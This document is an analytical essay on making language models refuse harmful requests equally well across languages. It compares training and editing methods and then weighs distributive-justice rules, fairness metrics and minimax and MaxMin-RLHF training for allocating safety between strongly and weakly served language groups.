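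The closest safety experiment is in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. It used preference training to restore the tendency to refuse in two Llama models from which it had been removed. One version of each model trained on 2,889 English examples, and another on 34,668 examples spread evenly over 12 European languages. The experiment's low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more training data than a language like Twi.

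| Unsafe response rate (%) | English-only training | Training in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, English | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| 8B model, low-resource average | 3.29 | 5.98 |
| 70B model, English | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 70B model, low-resource average | 9.06 | 0.77 |

Training on the weaker languages made the larger model much safer in them, with no loss in English. The smaller model, when trained on the multilingual data, gave more unsafe answers in English and in five of the six weaker languages, but fewer in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed in either case. English-only training also made the smaller model often stop replying in the user's language. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40%.

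These figures can't show whether languages compete, because the multilingual version had twelve times as many examples. With equal budgets, English would have received about 240 examples instead of 2,889.

The same researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. English training produced an unsafe response rate of 0.94% in English and 6.16% in Latvian. Latvian training produced 35.0% in English and 8.07% in Latvian, so it was worse for both groups. Of the six weaker languages, only Czech and Slovenian did better with training in their own language than with training in English. Moving all the training examples from a strong language to a weak one can therefore be a mistake even for a developer who cares only about the weak one. These runs didn't test mixtures of languages, which might still do better than either extreme. *Who Bridges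 Safety?* (2026) concluded that examples in strong languages contain useful safety knowledge, but that some examples in the weaker languages are needed for it to carry over reliably.

### Teaching a model from its own English answers

Some newer methods try to avoid the losses by reusing safeguards a model already has. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. If a harmful request is in Javanese, the student receives only that request. The teacher also receives the English version and instructions to reason in English before answering in Javanese. Because the model is good at refusing in English, the teacher usually gives a safe answer. Training then moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

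Not every word matters equally in a refusal, so the method puts more weight on some words than on others:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred word a probability of 20%, the weight is 0.72. If the student gives that word 95%, the weight falls to 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the teacher's certainty is high but the student gives its preferred word a low probability. The words at these points often decide whether an answer is a refusal. The method then rescales the weights within each answer.

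Llama-3-8B's average unsafe response rate across ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. The rate fell from 2.5% to 0.6% in English and from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili, which was not in the training data. The model's average general knowledge score across 15 languages stayed at 48.2, and its multilingual mathematics score rose from 56.0 to 58.1.

Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers lowered the same model's average unsafe response rate to 8.5%, but its general knowledge score fell from 48.2 to 17.7, and in English alone it fell from 62.5 to 28.3. Self-distillation made the model safer than this with almost no measured loss. A developer who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning might have concluded that making weak languages safer means losing more than half of the model's knowledge score in English.

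The method needs a model that already refuses well in a strong language and can write in the weak one. Qwen3-8B often failed the second condition in Swahili. Under one version of the method, Qin and colleagues still counted 63.8% of its Swahili answers as failures, 6.7% because they were unsafe and 57.1% because they were meaningless or irrelevant. Swahili speakers would get few harmful answers but also little help.

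A model can keep its scores on knowledge tests and still start refusing too many harmless requests, because few exam questions sound dangerous. Yoon and colleagues found that usefulness fell most on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Editing a small part of the model

Sparse weight editing changes a model without further training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first looked for "safety neurons", the units inside a model whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. In weak languages, harmful prompts often fail to produce the activity that English ones do. The method calculates a change to the weights leading into those neurons, which the researchers call ΔW, by making this sum as small as possible:

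‖X_weak ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

D is the gap between the activity that harmful prompts produce in the weak language and the target activity, which is taken from English. The first term is small when the edit closes that gap, the second when the edit has little effect on harmless prompts, and the third when the edit itself is small. γ and λ weight the last two terms. The researchers also restrict the edit to a few directions of change so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in a small sample. Solving the problem takes one calculation.

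The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 98 unsafe answers to 313 harmful Bengali prompts before the edit and 60 afterwards. In English the number fell from 16 to 3. The model's score fell from 32.0 to 31.6 in multilingual mathematics and from 49.4 to 49.2 in general knowledge. The edit thus made the model safer in both languages with very little measured loss in ability, although nearly one in five Bengali answers remained unsafe.

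Combining the edit with a training method called MPO worked much better. MPO teaches a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in English. The combination cut unsafe Bengali answers to 11 and unsafe English ones to zero. The mathematics score rose to 38.7, but the general knowledge score fell to 47.7.

However, the edit alone made answers in Hebrew slightly less safe in both Llama models that Liang and colleagues tested. Unsafe answers rose from 109 to 115 in one model and from 39 to 46 in the other. The counts come from Qwen3Guard, so differences this small may not be real.

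### Fixes that leave English alone

A developer can also limit the change to requests in weaker languages. The simplest way is to translate the request into English, let the model answer, and translate the answer back. English requests skip these steps, so the quality of their answers stays the same.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested translation on ordinary writing tasks. Translation made the 8B model's answers in low-resource languages more fluent and correct, but it helped the 70B model little because that model already did well without it. The test measured the quality of harmless answers, so it doesn't show how much safer translation makes a model. Liang and colleagues point out that a translator can lose the detail that makes a request dangerous, and that the extra steps make every answer slower or more expensive.

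A more precise fix is to adjust which requests a model refuses in a single language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers asked whether the models failed to recognise harm in the low-resource languages or recognised it but didn't refuse.

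A harmfulness score calculated from each model's internal activity, using only examples in high-resource languages, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages such as Swahili and Khmer. But harmful prompts in these languages tended to score lower than those in English, so they often fell below the level at which the model refuses.

Suppose harmful prompts score about 8 in English and 5 in Swahili, while harmless prompts that sound dangerous score up to 5 in English and 2 in Swahili. A model that refuses everything above 6 protects English speakers but not Swahili speakers. Lowering the cut-off to 4 protects both groups but also blocks some harmless English requests. Using separate cut-offs of 6 for English and 4 for Swahili removes this trade-off, because it protects both groups without blocking harmless requests in either language.

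Aziz and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each low-resource language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language. Their method strengthens the internal signal that leads to refusal when a prompt scores above the cut-off, and removes it otherwise. Across six languages and three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from about 10% to 12.7%. Average scores on a knowledge test in four of the languages stayed the same or rose slightly.

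The effect on harmless requests varied between languages. In Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B refused more harmful requests (90.4%, up from 66.6%) and fewer harmless ones (25.6%, down from 30.4%). In Sinhala, Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful requests (74.7%, up from 41.4%) but also more harmless ones (25.6%, up from 11.6%), so the speakers who gained the protection also faced the extra refusals.

If a developer switches this fix on only for prompts in Sinhala, the model's English answers don't change. That requires software to detect the prompt's language, which is harder when people mix languages. The developer also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model can't apply the fix. The researchers tested the fix only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

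### When the groups really compete

A developer who wants to help the worst-served users may be in one of three situations, and only one fully raises the moral question in the title.

Sometimes the model can improve for everyone. Self-distillation made Llama-3-8B safer in Swahili and in English without lowering its average knowledge or mathematics scores. If a fuller set of tests confirmed that no group had lost anything, the change would be justified under any rule that favours higher scores, whether it gives priority to the average or the minimum. The remaining objection would be that the money and staff time could have gone into something else. For their small experiment, Qin and colleagues estimated that generating answers for preference training would cost $1,200 and that self-distillation needed no such data. A company with a much larger model would also have to pay for computing and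 testing.

Sometimes the developer can confine the fix to one language, for example by setting a separate refusal cut-off for Sinhala. The change then doesn't affect safety or usefulness for English speakers. The developer still has to decide whether fewer unsafe answers are worth more refusals, but both affect only Sinhala speakers, though not necessarily the same ones. A teenager in distress may be safer, while a pharmacist asking about overdoses gets a refusal. Asking Sinhala speakers what they would prefer would help, since they bear the consequences.

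The hard situation is the one in which the groups truly compete. Every available way of making the model safer in Swahili makes it worse in English, and keeping English as it is leaves Swahili speakers with the weaker protection. Economists call an option Pareto-efficient when no group can be made better off without making another worse off. If both versions of a model are Pareto-efficient, no further engineering with the methods at hand will spare the developer the choice, and someone has to decide whose loss matters more. (A change that makes English worse without helping anyone is levelling down, which raises a different question.)

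The trained Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a real trade-off between safety in weaker languages and performance elsewhere. Its unsafe response rate in Bengali fell from 30.8% to 2.4%, but its score in English mathematics fell by 15.5 points. A developer who had only the original and the trained version would have to choose between safer responses in Bengali and better mathematics in English. But other options probably exist, since self-distillation did little harm to the performance of a closely related model. The developer should try other training data, a gentler first stage or a different method before concluding that safety in Bengali requires the loss in mathematics.

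## Five ways to combine group scores into one target

When improving one group's score means lowering another's, the developer needs a rule that combines the scores into one ranking of the versions. Five rules are in common use, and they don't all produce the same ranking, even in a very small example.

Suppose 1,000 people use a model, 900 of them in a language it handles well and 100 in one it handles poorly. The developer has four versions to choose from. Each version gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it serves each group, and both unsafe answers and needless refusals lower the score.

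| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong language (900 users) | 95 | 90 | 60 | 82 |
| Weak language (100 users) | 60 | 80 | 60 | 81 |
| Mean over all users | 91.5 | 89.0 | 60.0 | 81.9 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 80 | 60 | 81 |
| Gap | 35 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the formulas below, n is the number of users in a group, x is the group's score, N is the total number of users, and Σ means "add up over the groups". *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) gives similar group formulas for every rule here except the average.

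| Rule | The developer picks the version with | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Average | the highest Σ n·x / N | A |
| Prioritarian | the highest Σ n·x^(1−e)/(1−e) | A, then B once e passes about 2.8 |
| Maximin | the highest min(x) | D |
| Threshold | the highest Σ n·x / N among versions where min(x) ≥ t | B, if t is 75 |
| Parity | the lowest max(x) − min(x) | C |

### Who loses under the average rule

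A's mean is (900 × 95 + 100 × 60) / 1,000 = 91.5, and B's is (900 × 90 + 100 × 80) / 1,000 = 89. Choosing A over B gives 900 people 5 points each, or 4,500 in total, and takes 20 points each from 100 people, or 2,000 in total. The average rule compares only those two totals. It ignores who loses the points, so it would still favor A if the 2,000 points came from people who already scored 95.

"Average" is also ambiguous. The figures above count every user once, but multilingual leaderboards often count every language once. On that basis A scores 77.5, B 85, C 60 and D 81.5, so B wins without any special concern for the weak language. *Average Is Not Enough* (2023) warns that a summary figure can encode values its users don't mean to express. The choice between counting people and counting languages is an example.

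Either kind of average can hide many differences between groups. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) ranked models by their mean accuracy across languages. The top-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was not the best in 36 of the 91 languages.

### How much priority to give

The prioritarian rule also adds up everyone's scores, but it first transforms them so that an extra point counts for less the higher the score already is. The best-known transformations are the Atkinson family, which convert a score of x to x^(1−e)/(1−e). The number e sets how much priority lower scores get. When e is 0, the value is x, and the rule becomes the average rule. When e is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of x replaces it.

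Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, give a simple way to read e (which they write as γ). A small gain counts K^e times as much for one person as for another who is K times better off. For a user at 40, the same small gain counts twice as much as for a user at 80 if e is 1, four times as much if e is 2, and eight times as much if e is 3.

With e at 2, the value of a score is −1/x. The totals for A and B are:

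A: −(900/95 + 100/60) = −(9.47 + 1.67) = −11.14

B: −(900/90 + 100/80) = −(10.00 + 1.25) = −11.25

The totals are negative, but the higher one is still better, so A wins here. When e is 3, the value is −1/(2x²), and the totals are −0.06375 for A and −0.06337 for B, so B wins. A and B tie when e is about 2.8.

Totals like these are easier to interpret when converted back into scores. For each version, the next table shows the score that would be equally good overall if every user had it.

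| Strength of priority | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 60.0 | 81.9 |
| e = 1 | 90.7 | 88.9 | 60.0 | 81.9 |
| e = 2 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.0 | 81.9 |
| e = 3 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 81.9 |
| e = 10 | 76.3 | 88.3 | 60.0 | 81.9 |

A's combined score falls quickly as e rises because its weak group is far behind, while B's hardly changes. D overtakes B only when e reaches about 103, because going from B to D takes 8 points from each of 900 people and gives 1 point to each of 100 people.

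Baumann and colleagues use a simpler prioritarian formula, which multiplies the worst-off group's score by a fixed weight, k. If every user counts, B beats A once k exceeds 4,500/2,000, or 2.25, and D beats B only once k exceeds 7,200/100, or 72. This version may be easier to explain to a product team, but unlike the Atkinson formula, it gives the worst-off group the same extra weight whether that group is far behind or only just behind.

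How strongly a target prioritizes badly served users can affect a product's design as well as the ranking of finished models. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses the same family of formulas to work out how many questions a chatbot should ask before it guesses what a user wants. Its test data were 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and each question added 0.3 points of annoyance for the user. With no priority for badly served users, four questions were best. The chatbot then guessed the rest from common tastes, which suited most people but failed those with unusual ones. The best number rose to nine at a priority strength of 5, and to all ten at a strength of 10.

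### Why e is hard to set

No calculation gives the right e. One approach is to choose the value that fits our judgments about small trade-offs, but Nebel and Stefánsson's *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* shows that this can lead to extreme conclusions. Suppose a change would make one of two equally well-off people 1% better off and the other 0.5% worse off. Rejecting it seems to show a mild preference for equality. But anyone who rejects it and ranks outcomes with the Atkinson formula must also refuse to let half of a population become 2% worse off, however much the other half would gain. Under the formula, rejecting the small change requires an e of about 96.

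The reason is that when e is above 1, the value of a score approaches a ceiling as the score rises. Suppose e is 3 and two users both score 40. If one drops to 30, the other has to gain about 45 points to make up for it. If the first drops to 28, no gain to the other can make up for it. A developer should therefore test a candidate value on large trade-offs as well as small ones before adopting it.

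Unlike the average rule, the Atkinson formula also needs a meaningful zero. Adler and Treich describe this zero as a point of absolute priority, because the weight on a small gain grows without limit as a person approaches zero. The formula can't rank outcomes in which anyone is below zero.

Safety scores have no obvious zero. Suppose the real zero is 50, because a version with that score is already useless to the people it serves. Subtracting 50 from every score turns A into 45 and 10, and B into 40 and 30. A's mean is still 2.5 points higher than B's, so A still wins under the average rule. Under the prioritarian rule, however, B now wins once e passes about 0.96 instead of 2.8. Readers can therefore tell very little from e about how much priority the weak group gets unless they also know the scale.

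### Maximin and leximin

Maximin compares only the lowest scores, so D beats B by 81 to 80. The size of the other group's loss makes no difference. The strong language's score falls from 90 to 82, and D would still win if it fell to 81.

A developer following maximin could even accept an 8-point loss for 900 people in exchange for a one-point gain for the worst-served group. That gain could easily be due to chance, since a safe-answer rate of 80% measured on 315 prompts has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

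There is some evidence of this trade-off in training. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) compared ways of training one model on many languages. A method that concentrated on the worst language had the lowest worst-case raw error. But it did worst when each language was compared with a model trained on that language alone, because it had focused on hard languages at the expense of easy ones. Which language is worst off therefore depends on whether the developer uses raw scores or scores relative to what is achievable in each language.

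Maximin has a second weakness, which is easier to fix. A and C both have a lowest score of 60, so maximin ranks them equally, although A is 35 points better for 900 people and worse for nobody. Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", breaks such ties by comparing the versions' lowest scores first, then their second lowest, and so on until it finds a difference. A's scores are 60 and 95, while C's are both 60, so leximin ranks A higher.

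Ties in the worst group's score matter more when there are more groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that many models can share the same worst-group error and still treat the remaining groups very differently. Under leximin, a version with scores of 60, 80 and 82 beats one with 60, 70 and 95 because its second-worst group scores higher.

However, leximin only breaks exact ties, so a version that scored 61 in both languages would beat A, even though each of the 900 would score 34 points lower. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) notes that no single number can summarise a leximin ranking, whereas the average and prioritarian rules both give each option a score. A team that wants one figure to track weekly will therefore have to report the minimum and keep the tie-breaks separate.

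### Setting a minimum

With a threshold of 75, A and C fail because the weak language scores 60. B and D pass, and B wins because it has the higher mean. The rule is easy to state, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. A wins at 60 or below, B wins above 60 and up to 80, D wins above 80 and up to 81, and no version passes above 81.

A developer therefore needs a second rule for cases where no option passes. Suppose the threshold is 85. One method is to count the people below it, which gives 100 for both A and B and 1,000 for D, even though nobody in D is more than 4 points short. Another is to add up how many points each person falls short, which gives 2,500 for A, 500 for B and 3,100 for D. B ties with A under the first method and is the best choice under the second.

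*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes ten people who each need five units of food to survive but have only forty units between them. Equal shares of four units would satisfy parity, and would be the best option under maximin if it is applied to units of food, but everyone would die. An unequal division could save eight people.

Above the threshold, the rule gives the weaker group no special weight. A fifth version that scored 99 in the strong language and 75 in the weak one would have a mean of 96.6 and beat B, although the weaker group would lose 5 points and fall further behind. Nebel and Stefánsson mention a gentler form of the view, which gives extra weight to gains below the threshold and ordinary weight to gains above it. That form also ranks options that miss the threshold, so it needs no second instruction.

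### Equal scores at any level

Parity measures only the gap between group scores, so it ranks C first because both groups score 60. Every user in C is as badly off as the worst-served users in A. Moving from A to C is levelling down, since 900 people lose and nobody gains.

Real models show the same problem. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested 11 models on questions about local knowledge in 31 languages and reported the gap between each model's best and worst language. A version of Qwen2.5 had the smallest gap, 8 points, but answered only 2.5% of questions correctly on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 34.4%, and a gap of 34.8 points. A developer who chose by gap alone would have picked the Qwen2.5 model, which was nearly useless in every language. Hupkes and Bogoychev recommend reading the gap together with the average.

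Parity does share one practical advantage with a fixed minimum. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi observe that anyone can check whether a system meets either standard from its results alone. Checking maximin requires knowing what else was possible. An outside auditor who sees only version B can confirm that both groups score at least 75, but can't tell whether B has the highest achievable minimum without knowing about D, and usually only the developer knows which versions it rejected. The average and prioritarian rules also require knowing the alternatives, as does the second step of the threshold rule, which maximises the mean.

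### Raising the score by dropping a language

All five rules can reward excluding poorly served users if they count only current users. Suppose the developer releases version A and blocks the weak language. The 900 remaining users all score 95, so the figures improve under every rule, even though the model is no better and 100 people have lost access to it.

| | A with both languages | A without the weak language |
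|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91.5 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 95 |
| Gap | 35 | 0 |
| Meets a threshold of 75 | No | Yes |
| Prioritarian equivalent, e = 3 | 88.6 | 95 |

The reduced version of A beats B and D under every rule and ties with C on parity. Removing the worst-served group raises the score most under maximin, the rule that puts the most weight on that group.

Using totals instead of averages helps only sometimes. With e at 0, removing 100 people who score 60 lowers the total from 91,500 to 85,500, so removing them doesn't improve the result. When e is above 1, every user's value is negative, so removing anyone raises the total, even someone with a perfect score. Adler and Treich first state their formulas for a population of fixed size and treat changes in its size as a separate problem. Blocking a language changes the number of people counted, so the fixed-size assumption doesn't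 hold.

The same flaw penalises a developer for offering a model to more people. Suppose B's developer adds a third language with 50 users and a score of 70. The mean falls from 89 to 88.1, the lowest score falls from 80 to 70, the gap doubles to 20, and the model no longer meets a threshold of 75. Yet no existing user is worse off, and the 50 new users may benefit.

The remedy is to set the list of people before comparing versions and to count everyone on it. Anyone a version shuts out should be scored on what they would use instead. If the 100 people would turn to an older model that scores 40 for them, then A without the weak language has a mean of 89.5, a lowest score of 40 and a gap of 55. It is worse than the full version of A under all five rules. It still narrowly beats B under the average rule, so setting the list in advance removes the reward for exclusion but doesn't make the average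 rule prioritize the weak group.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer withdrawing a language to improve a safety score. But leaving a language out of the tests, as with Llama-2's missing Bengali score, has the same effect on the figures and can happen without any intent to deceive. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) suggests using translation quality as an inexpensive first check, since translation data cover far more languages than other benchmarks do. It also warns that translation quality predicts some abilities better than others, so a good translation score would not justify treating an untested language as safe.

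### Safety scores and well-being

Philosophers and economists developed these rules to compare how well people's lives go. Adler and Norheim describe each outcome as a list of well-being numbers, one per person, and the rules as ways of ranking such lists. A safety score is only a proxy for those numbers and can mislead in several ways.

A group's score is an average, so it can hide people who are much worse off. In version B, the weak language's score of 80 could mean that all 100 users score 80, or that 95 score 84 and five score 4. Maximin applied to languages would not detect those five.

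The score also leaves out how well off a person is overall. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, deliberately count only what people gain or lose through the system's decisions. This is workable for a developer that knows little about its users, but it can put Nasrin, the well-paid surgeon in the earlier example, among the worst off.

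A group's score can even rise while its members become worse off. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug whose side effects are more common in a minority group. A patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life if untreated, 0.8 years if treated with side effects, and none if treated without them. The hospital treats everyone whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, so it treats a smaller share of the minority. To equalise the treatment rates, it could start treating minority patients with only a 40% chance of avoiding side effects, but they would then lose an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 years, compared with 0.4 years if untreated.

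Errors in the scores can also change the decision. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that model judges tend to give higher scores in lower-resource languages. If a judge added 15 points to every score in the weak language, A's 60 would appear as 75. A would then meet the threshold and still have a higher mean than B, so the threshold rule would select A, the version that serves the weak group worst.

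## How fairness metrics and training objectives build in a rule

The loss developers train on and the fairness metric they report determine how models rank, just as a written rule would, though few developers say they follow maximin or the average rule.

A model's loss on one example measures how wrong its output is, and ordinary training lowers the mean loss over all examples. That mean equals Σ p·L, where L is a group's average loss and p is its share of the training data. This is the average rule, except that it counts training examples instead of users. Suppose 2% of the examples are in Swahili. Halving the Swahili loss from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the mean by 0.004. Cutting the loss in every other language by 0.005 lowers the mean by 0.0049, so training favours that small improvement over the large one in Swahili, even if Swahili speakers make up 10% of users.

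Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. For a chatbot, that would mean answering the same share of requests in each language. If 10% of English requests and 5% of Thai requests are harmful, a model that refused only the harmful ones would fail the requirement. It could pass by also refusing five harmless requests out of every 100 in Thai.

Metrics that require equal error rates avoid this problem by comparing similar requests. Equality of opportunity, as Hertweck and colleagues define it, requires equal rates of favourable decisions among the people who qualify for one. For a chatbot, this means refusing harmless requests at the same rate for each group. A developer can also require equal rates of unsafe responses to harmful requests. These metrics measure only the gap between groups, so a model that serves everyone equally badly, like version C in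 the earlier example, would satisfy them.

| Metric or objective | What it asks for | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training loss | The lowest mean loss over all training examples | Average |
| Demographic parity | The same share of requests answered in every language | Parity |
| Equal error rates | The same over-refusal or unsafe response rate in every language | Parity |
| Minimax group error | The lowest possible error in the worst group | Maximin |
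| Minimum rate constraint | The best average among models that reach a set rate in every group | Threshold |

### Minimax training, step by step

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give a procedure for finding a model whose worst group has the lowest achievable error. The developer starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the data, and trains a model to minimise the weighted loss. The developer then measures each group's loss, updates the weights and retrains, many times over. The update is:

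new weight = old weight × exp(step size × group's loss)

Suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.05 and 0.40, and the step size is 1. The new weights are 0.5 × 1.051 = 0.526 and 0.5 × 1.492 = 0.746, or about 0.41 and 0.59 when rescaled to add up to 1. If retraining with these weights changes the losses to 0.08 and 0.30, the next weights are about 0.36 and 0.64. A small group takes longer to gain influence. With starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same initial losses, the first update gives 0.86 and 0.14.

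The procedure produces one model per round and picks one at random for each case. To guarantee that the worst group's error is within ε of the best achievable, it needs ln(K) / (2ε²) rounds for K groups. For ten languages, that is about 460 rounds with an ε of five percentage points and about 11,500 with an ε of one point. Retraining a large language model that often is infeasible, so later methods for such models repeatedly adjust a single model.

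The guarantee also assumes that the developer can find the best possible model for any set of weights, which is true for simple methods such as linear regression but not for neural networks. In addition, a language with 100 examples has a margin of error about ten times as wide as one with 10,000, so the smallest group limits how far a developer can trust a good training result.

The procedure allows groups to overlap, so a developer could protect Swahili speakers, users in crisis, and Swahili speakers in crisis in the same run. The finished model also doesn't need a user's group as an input.

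### Capping the error instead of minimising it

Minimax training fails badly if the developer measures only unsafe answers, because no model can beat one that refuses everything. Diana and colleagues point out the same problem for classifiers, because one that always predicts "negative" never produces a false positive in any group.

The second procedure avoids this by minimising overall error while keeping every group's error below a cap. If overall error includes needless refusals and the cap applies to unsafe responses, a model that refuses everything no longer scores best. The cap is a minimum rate constraint, since an unsafe response rate of at most 5% is the same as a safe response rate of at least 95%.

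Each group keeps the weight it has from its share of the data and can receive extra weight on top:

new extra weight = old extra weight + step size × (group's loss − cap), or zero if that is negative

With losses of 0.05 and 0.40, a cap of 0.10 and a step size of 1, the first group gets no extra weight and the second gets 0.30, which brings their total weights to 0.50 and 0.80. If the second group's loss later falls below the cap, its extra weight shrinks, possibly to zero, and training moves back towards minimising average loss.

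The developer can't set the cap below the lowest achievable worst-group error. Setting it exactly at that level selects a minimax model, or the one with the lowest overall error if there are several. Raising the cap slightly can lower the overall error a lot, and the developer can check for this by trying several caps.

### Why equal error can't help the worst group more

Minimax training leaves every group at least as well off as equal error rates would. Suppose an equal-error model makes mistakes at a rate of 15% in every group. A minimax model of the same class has the lowest worst-group error available, so its error rate is at most 15% in its worst group, and therefore in every group.

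Suppose a minimax model, which minimizes the highest group error rate, has error rates of 4% and 12% for two groups. No model of the same class with equal error rates can get below 12%, so closing the gap means raising the first group's error to at least 12% with no benefit to the second. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of abuse at home. Most of the families in such a system may be disadvantaged, so making predictions worse for one group doesn't redistribute from rich to poor.

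The comparison covers only the error the developer measured. If equal error on one language test leads to very unequal harm in practice, or the reverse, this result doesn't show which model is fairer.

### Ruling out unnecessary harm

Minimax training, like maximin, ranks options only by the result for the worst-off group. It would therefore rank a model with error rates of 12%, 10% and 4% in three languages equal to one with rates of 12%, 6% and 4%.

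Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, therefore consider only Pareto-efficient models, to avoid "unnecessary harm", and choose the one with the lowest worst-group error. This restriction rules out the first model above. Their method doesn't choose between a model with error rates of 12%, 8% and 6% and one with rates of 12%, 9% and 3%, because each is better for some group. Leximin would pick the first of these because its second-worst error is lower.

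With two groups, parity and maximin lead to the same choice once the developer has excluded wasteful models, because the remaining model with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group error. With three groups, they can lead to different choices. A model with error rates of 10%, 10% and 3% has a gap of 7 points, while one with rates of 11%, 6% and 6% has a gap of 5. A developer following parity would choose the second model, even though its worst-served group has a higher error rate.

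Martinez and colleagues also show that if the input reveals which group a person belongs to, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, there is no trade-off between groups, and one model can give every group its best achievable result. A prompt in Bengali reveals its language, so where Bengali and English compete in practice, the likely causes are limited data, a model that is too small, or a crude training method. This fits the earlier finding that a separate refusal cut-off can protect speakers of one language without changing the answers in another.

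For users in a mental-health crisis, by contrast, even unlimited data may not remove the conflict with other users' needs. A nurse and a person planning an overdose may ask about a dangerous dose in the same words, and the model must give both the same answer unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them.

### Why one reward model fails a minority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a chatbot on preference data. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers.

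Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups of raters have different preferences, a single reward model learns the average of their choices, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that prefers a detailed answer 90% of the time, and 20% from a minority that prefers it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, so the reward model scores the detailed answer higher, and the chatbot learns to give the minority an answer it usually rejects. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers proved that a group's loss from pooling has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters falls.

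A group can lose out even when it is as large as the other group. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, imagine three possible answers. Half of the raters value them at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half at 0, 0.5 and 1. Once the developer pools the comparisons, the three answers look equally good, so the choice may be random, and one group may get an answer worth nothing to it.

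Keeping the groups separate shows the developer that the middle answer is a compromise, but the developer still needs a rule that selects it. All three answers have a total value of 1, so the average rule still ranks them equally. Maximin selects the middle answer because its lowest value is 0.5, compared with zero for the others. The Nash objective, which multiplies the groups' values, also selects it, giving it 0.25 and the others zero. With equally sized groups, the Nash objective ranks options exactly as the prioritarian rule does when e is 1, because that rule then adds the logarithms of the groups' values, and this sum is the logarithm of their product.

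### The MaxMin-RLHF experiment

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the chatbot that maximises:

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term discourages large changes to the chatbot, and β sets how strongly. Training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward. If the developer doesn't know which raters belong together, the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats both steps. The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance.

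In a first test with GPT-2, a small early language model, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with one reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

The second test used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

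The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained chatbot's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B in one of three datasets.

| Training method | Group A win rate (%) | Group B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| One reward model, A twice as large | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| One reward model, A ten times as large | 55.1 | 45.1 |
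| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 |

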